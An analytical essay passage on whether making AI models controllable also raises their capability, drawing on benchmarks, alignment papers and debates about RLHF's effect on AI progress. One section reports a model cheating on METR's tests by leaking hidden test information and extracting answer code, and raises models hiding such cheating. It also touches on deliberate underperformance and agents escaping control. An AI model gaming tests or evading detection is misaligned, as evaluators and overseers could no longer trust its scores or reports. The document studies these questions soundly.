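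A readiness to serve any goal a user might state makes a model steerable, but it is general only across the goals of the people the model obeys. Unlike better programming skills, greater obedience would not help a system pursue a goal that all of those people opposed. This limit counts against the possible defense that such readiness is general enough to be called a capability.

The multiplication is only an illustration. It assumes that success never comes by luck and that the factors are independent, so that a method can raise one without changing the others. These assumptions may not hold for real models. If model A had been attempting only the easier half of its tasks, it might succeed at only 0.4 of the harder half once it started trying them. Its average execution would fall to 0.6, and its overall success rate would be 0.54 instead of 0.72. A tester who expected 0.72 might conclude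 that the control method had damaged the model's programming ability, when the model had only started to attempt harder problems.

### A system that cannot be brought to try

All definitions of this kind face a well-known objection. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) adapts the classic case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to it and is unable to try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, because there is nothing wrong with his hands. The conditional is true, so the definition implies that Larry can take a piece, but it seems that he can't.

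Harding and Sharadin discuss a version of this case for AI, in which RLHF works so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. People would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so minimal.

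Harding and Sharadin mention a repaired definition from earlier work by Mandelkern and colleagues, on which an agent can do $X$ if some action is practically available to it and it would do $X$ if it tried that action. The action need not be $X$ itself. Mandelkern describes a skilled darts player who unknowingly sees left and right reversed. She can hit the left side of the board, because she will hit it if she tries to hit the right. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose to measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out.

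Kittle argues that the repair fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as practically available if the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it. But if Larry doesn't know about his aversion, he could think the matter over, decide to take a piece of candy, and still be unable to try. Kittle adds that if the added condition does not capture what it takes to be able to try, cases like Larry's remain a problem. If it does, it is already a full account of ability, because in these theories trying to do something is simply acting, so the conditional adds nothing.

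The dilemma is less serious for Harding and Sharadin, because they define trying by what best explains an output and availability by a probability. But probability is a poor guide to ability, as two of the philosophers' examples show. The professor is able to walk out of her talk, though she is very unlikely to. Likewise, a model that almost never attempts a task may be disinclined rather than unable. A slight chance of doing something also isn't enough to make someone able to do it. Kittle imagines Kasumi, who has no idea that she has entered a prize draw. She has a 0.01% chance of getting a phone call to say she has won a car, which she could then claim by confirming a few details. The call never comes, so although she might have claimed the car, doing so was never in her power. Similarly, an undiscovered string of tokens that would set a model to work on a task does not put the task within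 anyone's reach.

Under the repaired definition, a model has an ability only if an attempt is available to it, so a control method that makes an attempt available for the first time gives the model a new ability. This supports the defender in only a few of the disputed cases, since most control methods make a model do more often what it already does sometimes. DeepSeek-Coder already gave the correct token a fairly high score before anyone intervened, and model A was already attempting half its tasks. A defender might answer that availability comes in degrees, so every improvement in disposition makes a model slightly more able. The professor is a counterexample to that too, because she does not become more able to leave the room as she gets bored with her own talk.

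It can make sense to call something a capability even when nobody can use it. Kittle borrows the case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown while tied to a chair. Ben can still swim, and though his skill can't help the child, it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to untie him. A model behind a perfect filter is in a similar position. Ordinary users can't use its hidden competence, but a developer deciding whether to publish the model's parameters has to take it into account, because people who download the parameters can run the model without the filter.

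The system might also be able to use a competence that no person can elicit. A model could use knowledge in making plans even though no prompt or fine-tuning gets it to state that knowledge, just as people have skills they can't put into words. Researchers would find this hard to establish from outside, because a good plan shows that the model had some way of producing it, but not that it used that particular knowledge. Such a competence would bear directly on takeover risk, so a definition of capability that left it out would be a bad one for safety purposes. The argument doesn't depend on whether the definition also covers competences that neither the system nor any person could ever use.

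### What researchers and regulators assume

People who test AI models have generally treated capability and disposition as different things. In the main text of their 2021 paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues informally describe a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what people want but "chooses" not to (the quotation marks are theirs).

In *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes tried to get more people to measure misalignment in existing models. She thought a model's overall alignment would be difficult to measure, but that obvious cases of misalignment would be fairly easy to demonstrate and even to quantify. Her project would make little sense if alignment and capability were the same thing, since ordinary benchmarks would already measure both.

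European regulation also separates the two. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and it came out on July 10, 2025, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of risk. The 14 capabilities include offensive cyber capabilities, operating autonomously, using tools and evading human oversight. The ten propensities, which the chapter describes as "inclinations or tendencies", begin with "misalignment with human intent". As the Georgetown research centre CSET points out, companies have to examine both when they look for risks.

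Controllability is not among the 14 capabilities. The chapter describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so the ability belongs to people, not the model. This matches the distinction between user ability and model ability, although cataloguing risks did not require settling the philosophical question.

The chapter's categories do not always match Harding and Sharadin's. The chapter lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, while Harding and Sharadin make reliability part of having an ability. Its glossary also describes elicitation, the process of bringing out what a model can do, partly as work to "systematically enhance" capabilities. Harding and Sharadin would say that elicitation improves performance without changing the ability. But the chapter's practical requirements fit their view well, because they rest on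 the assumption that a model can have capabilities that ordinary use does not reveal. Testers must use techniques such as fine-tuning and careful prompting to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including when the model deliberately underperforms. They must also be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

Benchmark scores still matter under the Code because a company can do less work on a new model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The requirement for strong elicitation applies to these tests too. A method that raised a model's score from 0.36 to 0.72 by changing only its disposition would therefore not disqualify it, provided the testers had already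 got the earlier model to try every time. The earlier model would then have scored 0.72 as well.

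## Whether control and competence move together in real systems

The measured-effect version of the claim is that methods which give users more control also raise test performance. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after applying such a method, since definitions cannot settle it. OpenAI published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2022.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by hiring 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and rank the model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers and then used the rankings for RLHF.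 The resulting model, InstructGPT, had versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

The contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had well-chosen examples in its prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

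The small model probably did better because it more often attempted what people had asked for, not because it was more competent than a model over a hundred times its size. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to obey explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The toxicity tests also suggest that users had gained control. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about equally toxic text when the prompt gave no such instruction, and much more toxic text when the prompt asked for it.

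Standard tests are a better guide to competence than preference ratings. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing the reinforcement learning with further training on predicting ordinary text. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and kept its preference ratings, but it remained behind on the other three tests. Increasing $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the original model, worked less well because it reduced reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

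The measured-effect version, which claims that control raises performance on tests that don't depend on following instructions, is therefore false as a general rule. One of the field's most successful control methods lowered scores on four standard tests, and three of the four scores stayed below GPT-3's even after the developers adjusted the method. A defender could reply that these were the wrong tests, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. That is a fair point about user capability, but a defender who makes it has given up the measured-effect version.

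### What fine-tuning adds

When researchers asked GPT-3 what a variable in one piece of code was for, it answered the question about half the time. The largest InstructGPT model answered questions about code reliably, although code was a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. This suggests that fine-tuning drew out a competence GPT-3 already had.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, when it predicts large amounts of text, and alignment then teaches it which formats to use with people. If the hypothesis is correct, control methods can raise performance while leaving competence almost unchanged.

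"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most of these examples came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote many of the rest. On 300 new prompts, raters judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. Raters also tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

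Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a little fine-tuning is enough to teach style, and raters respond strongly to style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) therefore used benchmarks with objective answers. In the Llama and Mistral models it tested, performance kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. On maths and multi-step reasoning questions, a handful of examples fixed the style of the answers but left accuracy well short of its limit. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

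In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the last layer of the original Llama 2 model to imitate its chat version. The last layer turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They left the earlier layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, unchanged.

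Changing the last layer eliminated harmful and toxic answers in their tests, as the full chat training had. But it recovered an average of only 58% of the chat model's improvement on grade-school maths, and 78% on a test of truthfulness. One maths problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The original model adds the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and answers \$203. With the new last layer, it correctly works out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but adds them up to \$894. The chat model gives the right total, \$694.

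The boundary at the last layer is somewhat arbitrary. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what a last layer can express. They ask instead how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

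$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers tried many methods and reported the shortest programs they found.

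None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 30% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without help. One of the programs, just 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that small holds far too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

But the full training that developers do after pretraining also raised the best achievable score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, with programs of any length they tried. They got 82.8% from the finished version. The developers had included GSM8K training problems in the later training, which might explain part of the difference. This also makes the result poor evidence about control methods, because the developers were teaching the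 model maths and obedience at the same time.

These tests suggest that the hypothesis is about right for refusals and style but wrong for maths. A control method that mainly changes how a model responds to people can therefore change almost nothing but its disposition. But when a developer's finished model scores higher than its pretrained one, some of the gain probably comes from greater competence.

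### Success in many attempts

Reinforcement learning is now also a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment on a one-billion-parameter model in which a little supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether such improvements are new abilities or better use of old ones.

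They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The reward is 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This method rewards correctness rather than obedience, but someone who asks a maths question usually wants the right answer, so premise 1 of the argument applies to this method too.

The measure they used, pass@k, gives a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

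$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model solves each of them on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1, the ordinary average score, rises from 5% to 54%. Its pass@100 falls from about 99% to 60%, and the original model does better whenever both get 18 or more attempts per problem.

Real models followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,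 while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead improved results at every number of attempts.

They concluded that current training of this kind makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, this conclusion concerns producibility, not competence. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts cannot reliably solve it. If training raises its success rate to 90%, either the model was seldom really trying to solve the problem before, or it has become more competent.

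Some of the base models' failures look like failures to attempt the problem. The researchers put no solved examples in the prompts, and without them the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text. But nobody has separated those failures from those in which a model tried but reasoned incorrectly, so the size of the gain in competence is unknown.

Later papers have disputed whether the base models were really solving the problems. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts it has many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) finds the same crossover in pass@k, but argues that flawed solutions inflate the base model's score. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

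Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They checked the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. That is a small sample from an easy benchmark. The reply covers more problems but relies on another AI model to judge the reasoning. The same crossover appeared in programming, which is better evidence than either because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

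The limit may also depend on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The original finding covered only the methods in use in early 2025, so the two are compatible.

### Reasoning models that ignore instructions

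If control and competence were the same thing, training that improves a model's maths should also make it better at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They took 420 maths problems, from primary school to competition level, and added one to three constraints to each, such as answering in fewer than 500 words, using no commas or ending with a particular sentence. A program could check every constraint, so scoring did not depend on anyone's judgement.

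The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems. A model with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 4 billion. *ReasonIF* (2025) found lower rates when the instructions concerned the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. Every open model it tested complied in less than 25% of cases, and they did worse on harder problems. These models are at least a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

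Fu and colleagues also trained several models themselves. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning here means training on correct solutions written by a stronger reasoning model.

| Training | Satisfied all constraints (%) | Average maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
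| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for correct format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The version that became best at maths satisfied the constraints less than half as often as the original. In the three other models, most kinds of training also reduced compliance, but by much less. The training that most improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths score, from 20.68% to 40.65%, lowered its compliance from 9.76% to 8.57%, a difference of only five problems out of 420. All four models followed few instructions even before this training.

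The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since the smallest model improved on both measures with the format reward. The 23 finished models don't show a tradeoff either. The six that satisfied all the constraints more than 40% of the time each solved at least 68% of the maths problems when there were no constraints. The three that did so less than 10% of the time each solved fewer than 47%. But comparing different companies' models can make control and competence look more closely linked than they are, because developers who are good at improving one are probably good at improving the other, or put more effort into both.

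Most of these experiments test the converse of the measured-effect claim, since they raise competence and then measure control. Two test the claim directly, and in both, users gained control but measured performance fell. In the first, researchers repeated the constraints to the model at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of problems on which it met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share it answered correctly from 70.0% to 63.8%. In the second, researchers continued a small model's reinforcement learning but gave no reward for responses longer than about 1,000 tokens. Compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while the average maths score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%.

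Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer, so the instruction has less influence. If they are right, the conflict is a side effect of how these models work and doesn't show that a competent system must be hard to control.

### Reliability of agents

An AI agent can take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking, so users need to know that it will behave the same way tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another test, τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, simulated technical faults and asked the agents how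 confident they were.

They designed their twelve measures to be independent of accuracy. For instance, they measure outcome consistency by taking the share $p$ of attempts at each task that succeed, calculating $(2p-1)^2$, and averaging over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, and 0.04 if the agent solves it three times out of five, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score.

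Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many agents still did worse when a request was reworded, although they handled technical faults well.

Reliability differs from controllability because, as the researchers point out, an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues a goal its user did not intend. Inconsistency is also partly a lack of competence, so an agent's average score can overstate its competence. The measures closest to control are how well the agent copes with rewording and how often it obeys the operator's rules, such as checking a customer's identity before making changes.

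On the second of these, control and capability did rise together, with the most capable model from each company breaking the fewest rules. The researchers think developers may have trained for this deliberately, because consistency, which has had less attention, improved much less. The evidence is limited, because an AI model judged the violations and the study covered only two benchmarks. But it suggests that developers can't count on control improving by itself as models become more accurate.

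### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model had cheated.

METR begins with a set of software tasks and the time each one takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model attempts the tasks, and METR estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon measures human working time, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model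 works for 11 hours.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

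METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the middle one has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. It did the work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

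Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three out of five) if those attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A 16-hour task is therefore beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two.

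Now suppose a control method stops the cheating and changes nothing else. The model properly solves four of the five tasks it used to cheat on and fails the fifth. It has then solved seven out of ten, whichever rule applies.

| How cheating counts | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Example before the control method | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 30% | 70% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 60% | 70% |
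| As success | Over 270 hours | 80% | 70% |

The same control method looks like a large advance in capability under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and like a setback if cheating counts as success. The model's programming skill is the same in both cases. Under the usual rule, the test partly measures whether the model keeps to the intended task, so better control raises the score almost by definition. If cheating counts as success, the test measures whether the model can pass by any means, and better control leaves it fewer ways to pass.

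The usual rule makes sense for a customer deciding whether to use the model, since a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers is useless to them. It is less suitable for estimating competence, because an attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Leaving those attempts out resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding outputs that were not directed at the task. But a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it can't do. If the model in the example could solve only one of the five tasks properly, its true success rate would be 40%, and leaving out the cheating attempts would overstate it. Cheating can also take skill, and finding a way around a test's restrictions is a kind of competence that matters for takeover risk.

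A better measurement would get the model to attempt every task in the intended way and then retest it, as in the earlier three-factor example. METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might get it to attempt more of the tasks as intended.

The usual rule can only penalize cheating that METR detects, so a model that learned to hide its cheating would also appear to have a longer time horizon, even though its users had gained no more control over it. METR considers it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and would worry that a later model with far fewer visible faults had learned to evade detection.

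A model that never cheats could still be hard to control, because cheating is only one way to depart from what a user intends. The reasoning models that went over a word limit were not cheating, and neither is an airline agent that refunds the wrong amount. A time horizon reflects failures like these only if they make the model fail a task's tests.

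## Whether more control makes AI more useful and speeds its development

Control methods could speed up AI development without making any model more competent. For that to happen, better control has to attract users, their use has to bring in revenue and investment, and the money has to produce stronger systems sooner than they would otherwise arrive. InstructGPT supports the first step, since people preferred a small model that did as they asked to a much larger one that often didn't. The later steps are harder to establish. A control method could make a product popular and still barely change when more powerful systems arrive, if investors would have spent the money anyway or another method would have worked nearly as well.

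### Nielsen's argument

Michael Nielsen made this argument in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (September 2023), which compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He calls work on RLHF and similar methods "extremely accelerationist" because it made chatbots attractive to customers, to developers who build other products on them, to investors and to governments.

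Nielsen likens these methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. The trigger adds nothing to the force of the explosion, just as a control method may add nothing to a model's competence, but it makes the bomb worth building. The comparison therefore supports the version of the argument that rests on consequences. It doesn't support Nielsen's further claim that "most concrete alignment work is capabilities work", because a trigger isn't an explosive, even if it leads people to build more bombs.

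In 2023 Nielsen was torn because practical alignment work might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, or might hasten a bad outcome with little or no improvement in the odds. By April 2025 he had a firmer view. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because their customers want well-behaved products, so there will be plenty of it whatever any one researcher does. Nielsen considers it more important to keep dangerous technologies from spreading, because he thinks the power that AI confers matters more than who holds it, but nobody makes much money from that work.

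The two halves of this position are in tension. If companies would do the work anyway, a researcher who does it adds little safety but also little speed. That is a good reason to work on something else, but a weaker reason to believe, as Nielsen says he does, that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He adds that he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

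In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript criticizing his own essay. Many readers had taken him to mean that nobody should align advanced AI. He replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for an aspiring Olympic swimmer. Stronger arms help up to a point, but a swimmer who trains nothing else gets worse at swimming.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised the harder objection that if a single AI system ends up dominating the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replies that alignment work has probably brought that outcome closer in time while making it less likely, though he admits that the issue is very complicated. He also worries that the work he prefers, on governance and defensive technology, will depend more and more on AI and so strengthen the same companies. If it does, his argument also counts against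 much work besides alignment.

### What would have happened without RLHF

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, accepts that RLHF makes AI products more useful but denies that his research on it sped up AI development by much. He argues that RLHF contributed little to AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF for commercial reasons as it became more valuable. He also expects safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to be small in general, since there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed up development.

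In a footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included some early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also doubts that holding RLHF back would have made anyone safer. He argues that people would have underestimated what models could do, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they noticed the models' abilities. He thinks most useful safety work will come when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, which makes early delay less valuable than late delay. He compares holding RLHF back to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

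He argues that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same ingredients as RLHF. But he rejects the idea that any improvement to RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment, and says researchers have to show that their work addresses an important failure.

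Readers disputed much of this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One replied that delay would be worthwhile if people used it to decide not to rush ahead, and that more advanced AI would help reckless developers as well as careful ones. In the longest exchange, another commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed. He thought people would have noticed that progress sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

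OpenAI had released two models that partly isolate the effect of RLHF. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A commenter who had tested text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT far better at conversation on the day ChatGPT came out. Neither observation is conclusive, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between models.

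Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically when it appeared in early 2023. Christiano's main critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. But the belief that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained the model badly.

Even if Christiano is right, his reply defends only RLHF, not control methods in general. His alternative, training on examples of good dialogue, is also a control method, because it too gets a model to do what its users ask. Nielsen compares ChatGPT with a chatbot that nobody had managed to control, while Christiano compares it with one that OpenAI had controlled by other means. Both could be correct, because ChatGPT's success may have required some method of control but no particular one. Christiano's comparison is the relevant one for a researcher choosing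 a project, while Nielsen's is more relevant to whether control in general speeds up AI.

The two sides of the ChatGPT dispute were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to that, or 2% to 5%. He estimated that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money attracted by ChatGPT seemed more likely than other AI spending to go towards general human-level AI. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks, while on Christiano's view RLHF's share would be a small part of one to four weeks.

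These are guesses by two well-informed people, not measurements, and they cover a single product. They still show that someone can accept the whole causal chain and conclude that it shortened the time available by a month or two. The toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, by comparison, considers a result that shortens it by two years. Beyond the lost time, the critic feared that regulation would be harder to achieve, because Microsoft and Google were both committed to the race and there were more companies to restrain.

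OpenAI's later growth doesn't settle the matter, because it fits both the critic's view that RLHF made chatbots into products and Christiano's view that the demand was coming anyway. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

One commenter tried to avoid the numbers by posing a dilemma: if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but if RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to learn from it and companies also had an extra year to sell it. Christiano's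 defence therefore depends on safety research having gained more from the head start than the industry did.

### Whether profit requires alignment

Byrnes has also questioned the assumption that companies must align an AI system before they can profit from it. He has in mind agents that learn how the world works and make plans to obtain reward. Their programmers choose what to reward, much as evolution gave people innate drives such as hunger. Nobody knows which rewards would produce an honest, kind agent, and Byrnes thinks almost nobody is working on the question. But a company could build a very useful agent without answering it. Some sociopaths are highly competent, and an agent like them could do science, invent tools and carry out complicated plans. It would be profitable until it escaped control and pursued its own interests. Byrnes points out that slaves were economically useful to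 their masters without sharing their masters' goals.

This shows that profit does not require intent alignment, at least for a while. But the owner of such an agent benefits from it only because they can keep it confined and make cooperation its best option, which by the definitions used here is a high degree of control over an agent with a bad disposition. Nielsen's argument still holds for methods that make systems obey. It applies much less to research on systems' ultimate goals, because companies could sell their products without that research. Such research wouldn't speed up AI much, and the market wouldn't supply it.

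When someone told Byrnes that AI companies already work hard to make chatbots honest and cooperative, he replied that he was talking about a different kind of AI. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) says he expects large language models to stop improving before AI transforms the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying he regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs get better every year and still won't take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

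Byrnes's agents are therefore hypothetical, and the behaviour of current models is only indirect evidence about them. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached him after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and accepting correction. Byrnes still expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless. If he is right, the good behaviour that helps sell today's tools will be weak evidence about whether developers can trust later systems.

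### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

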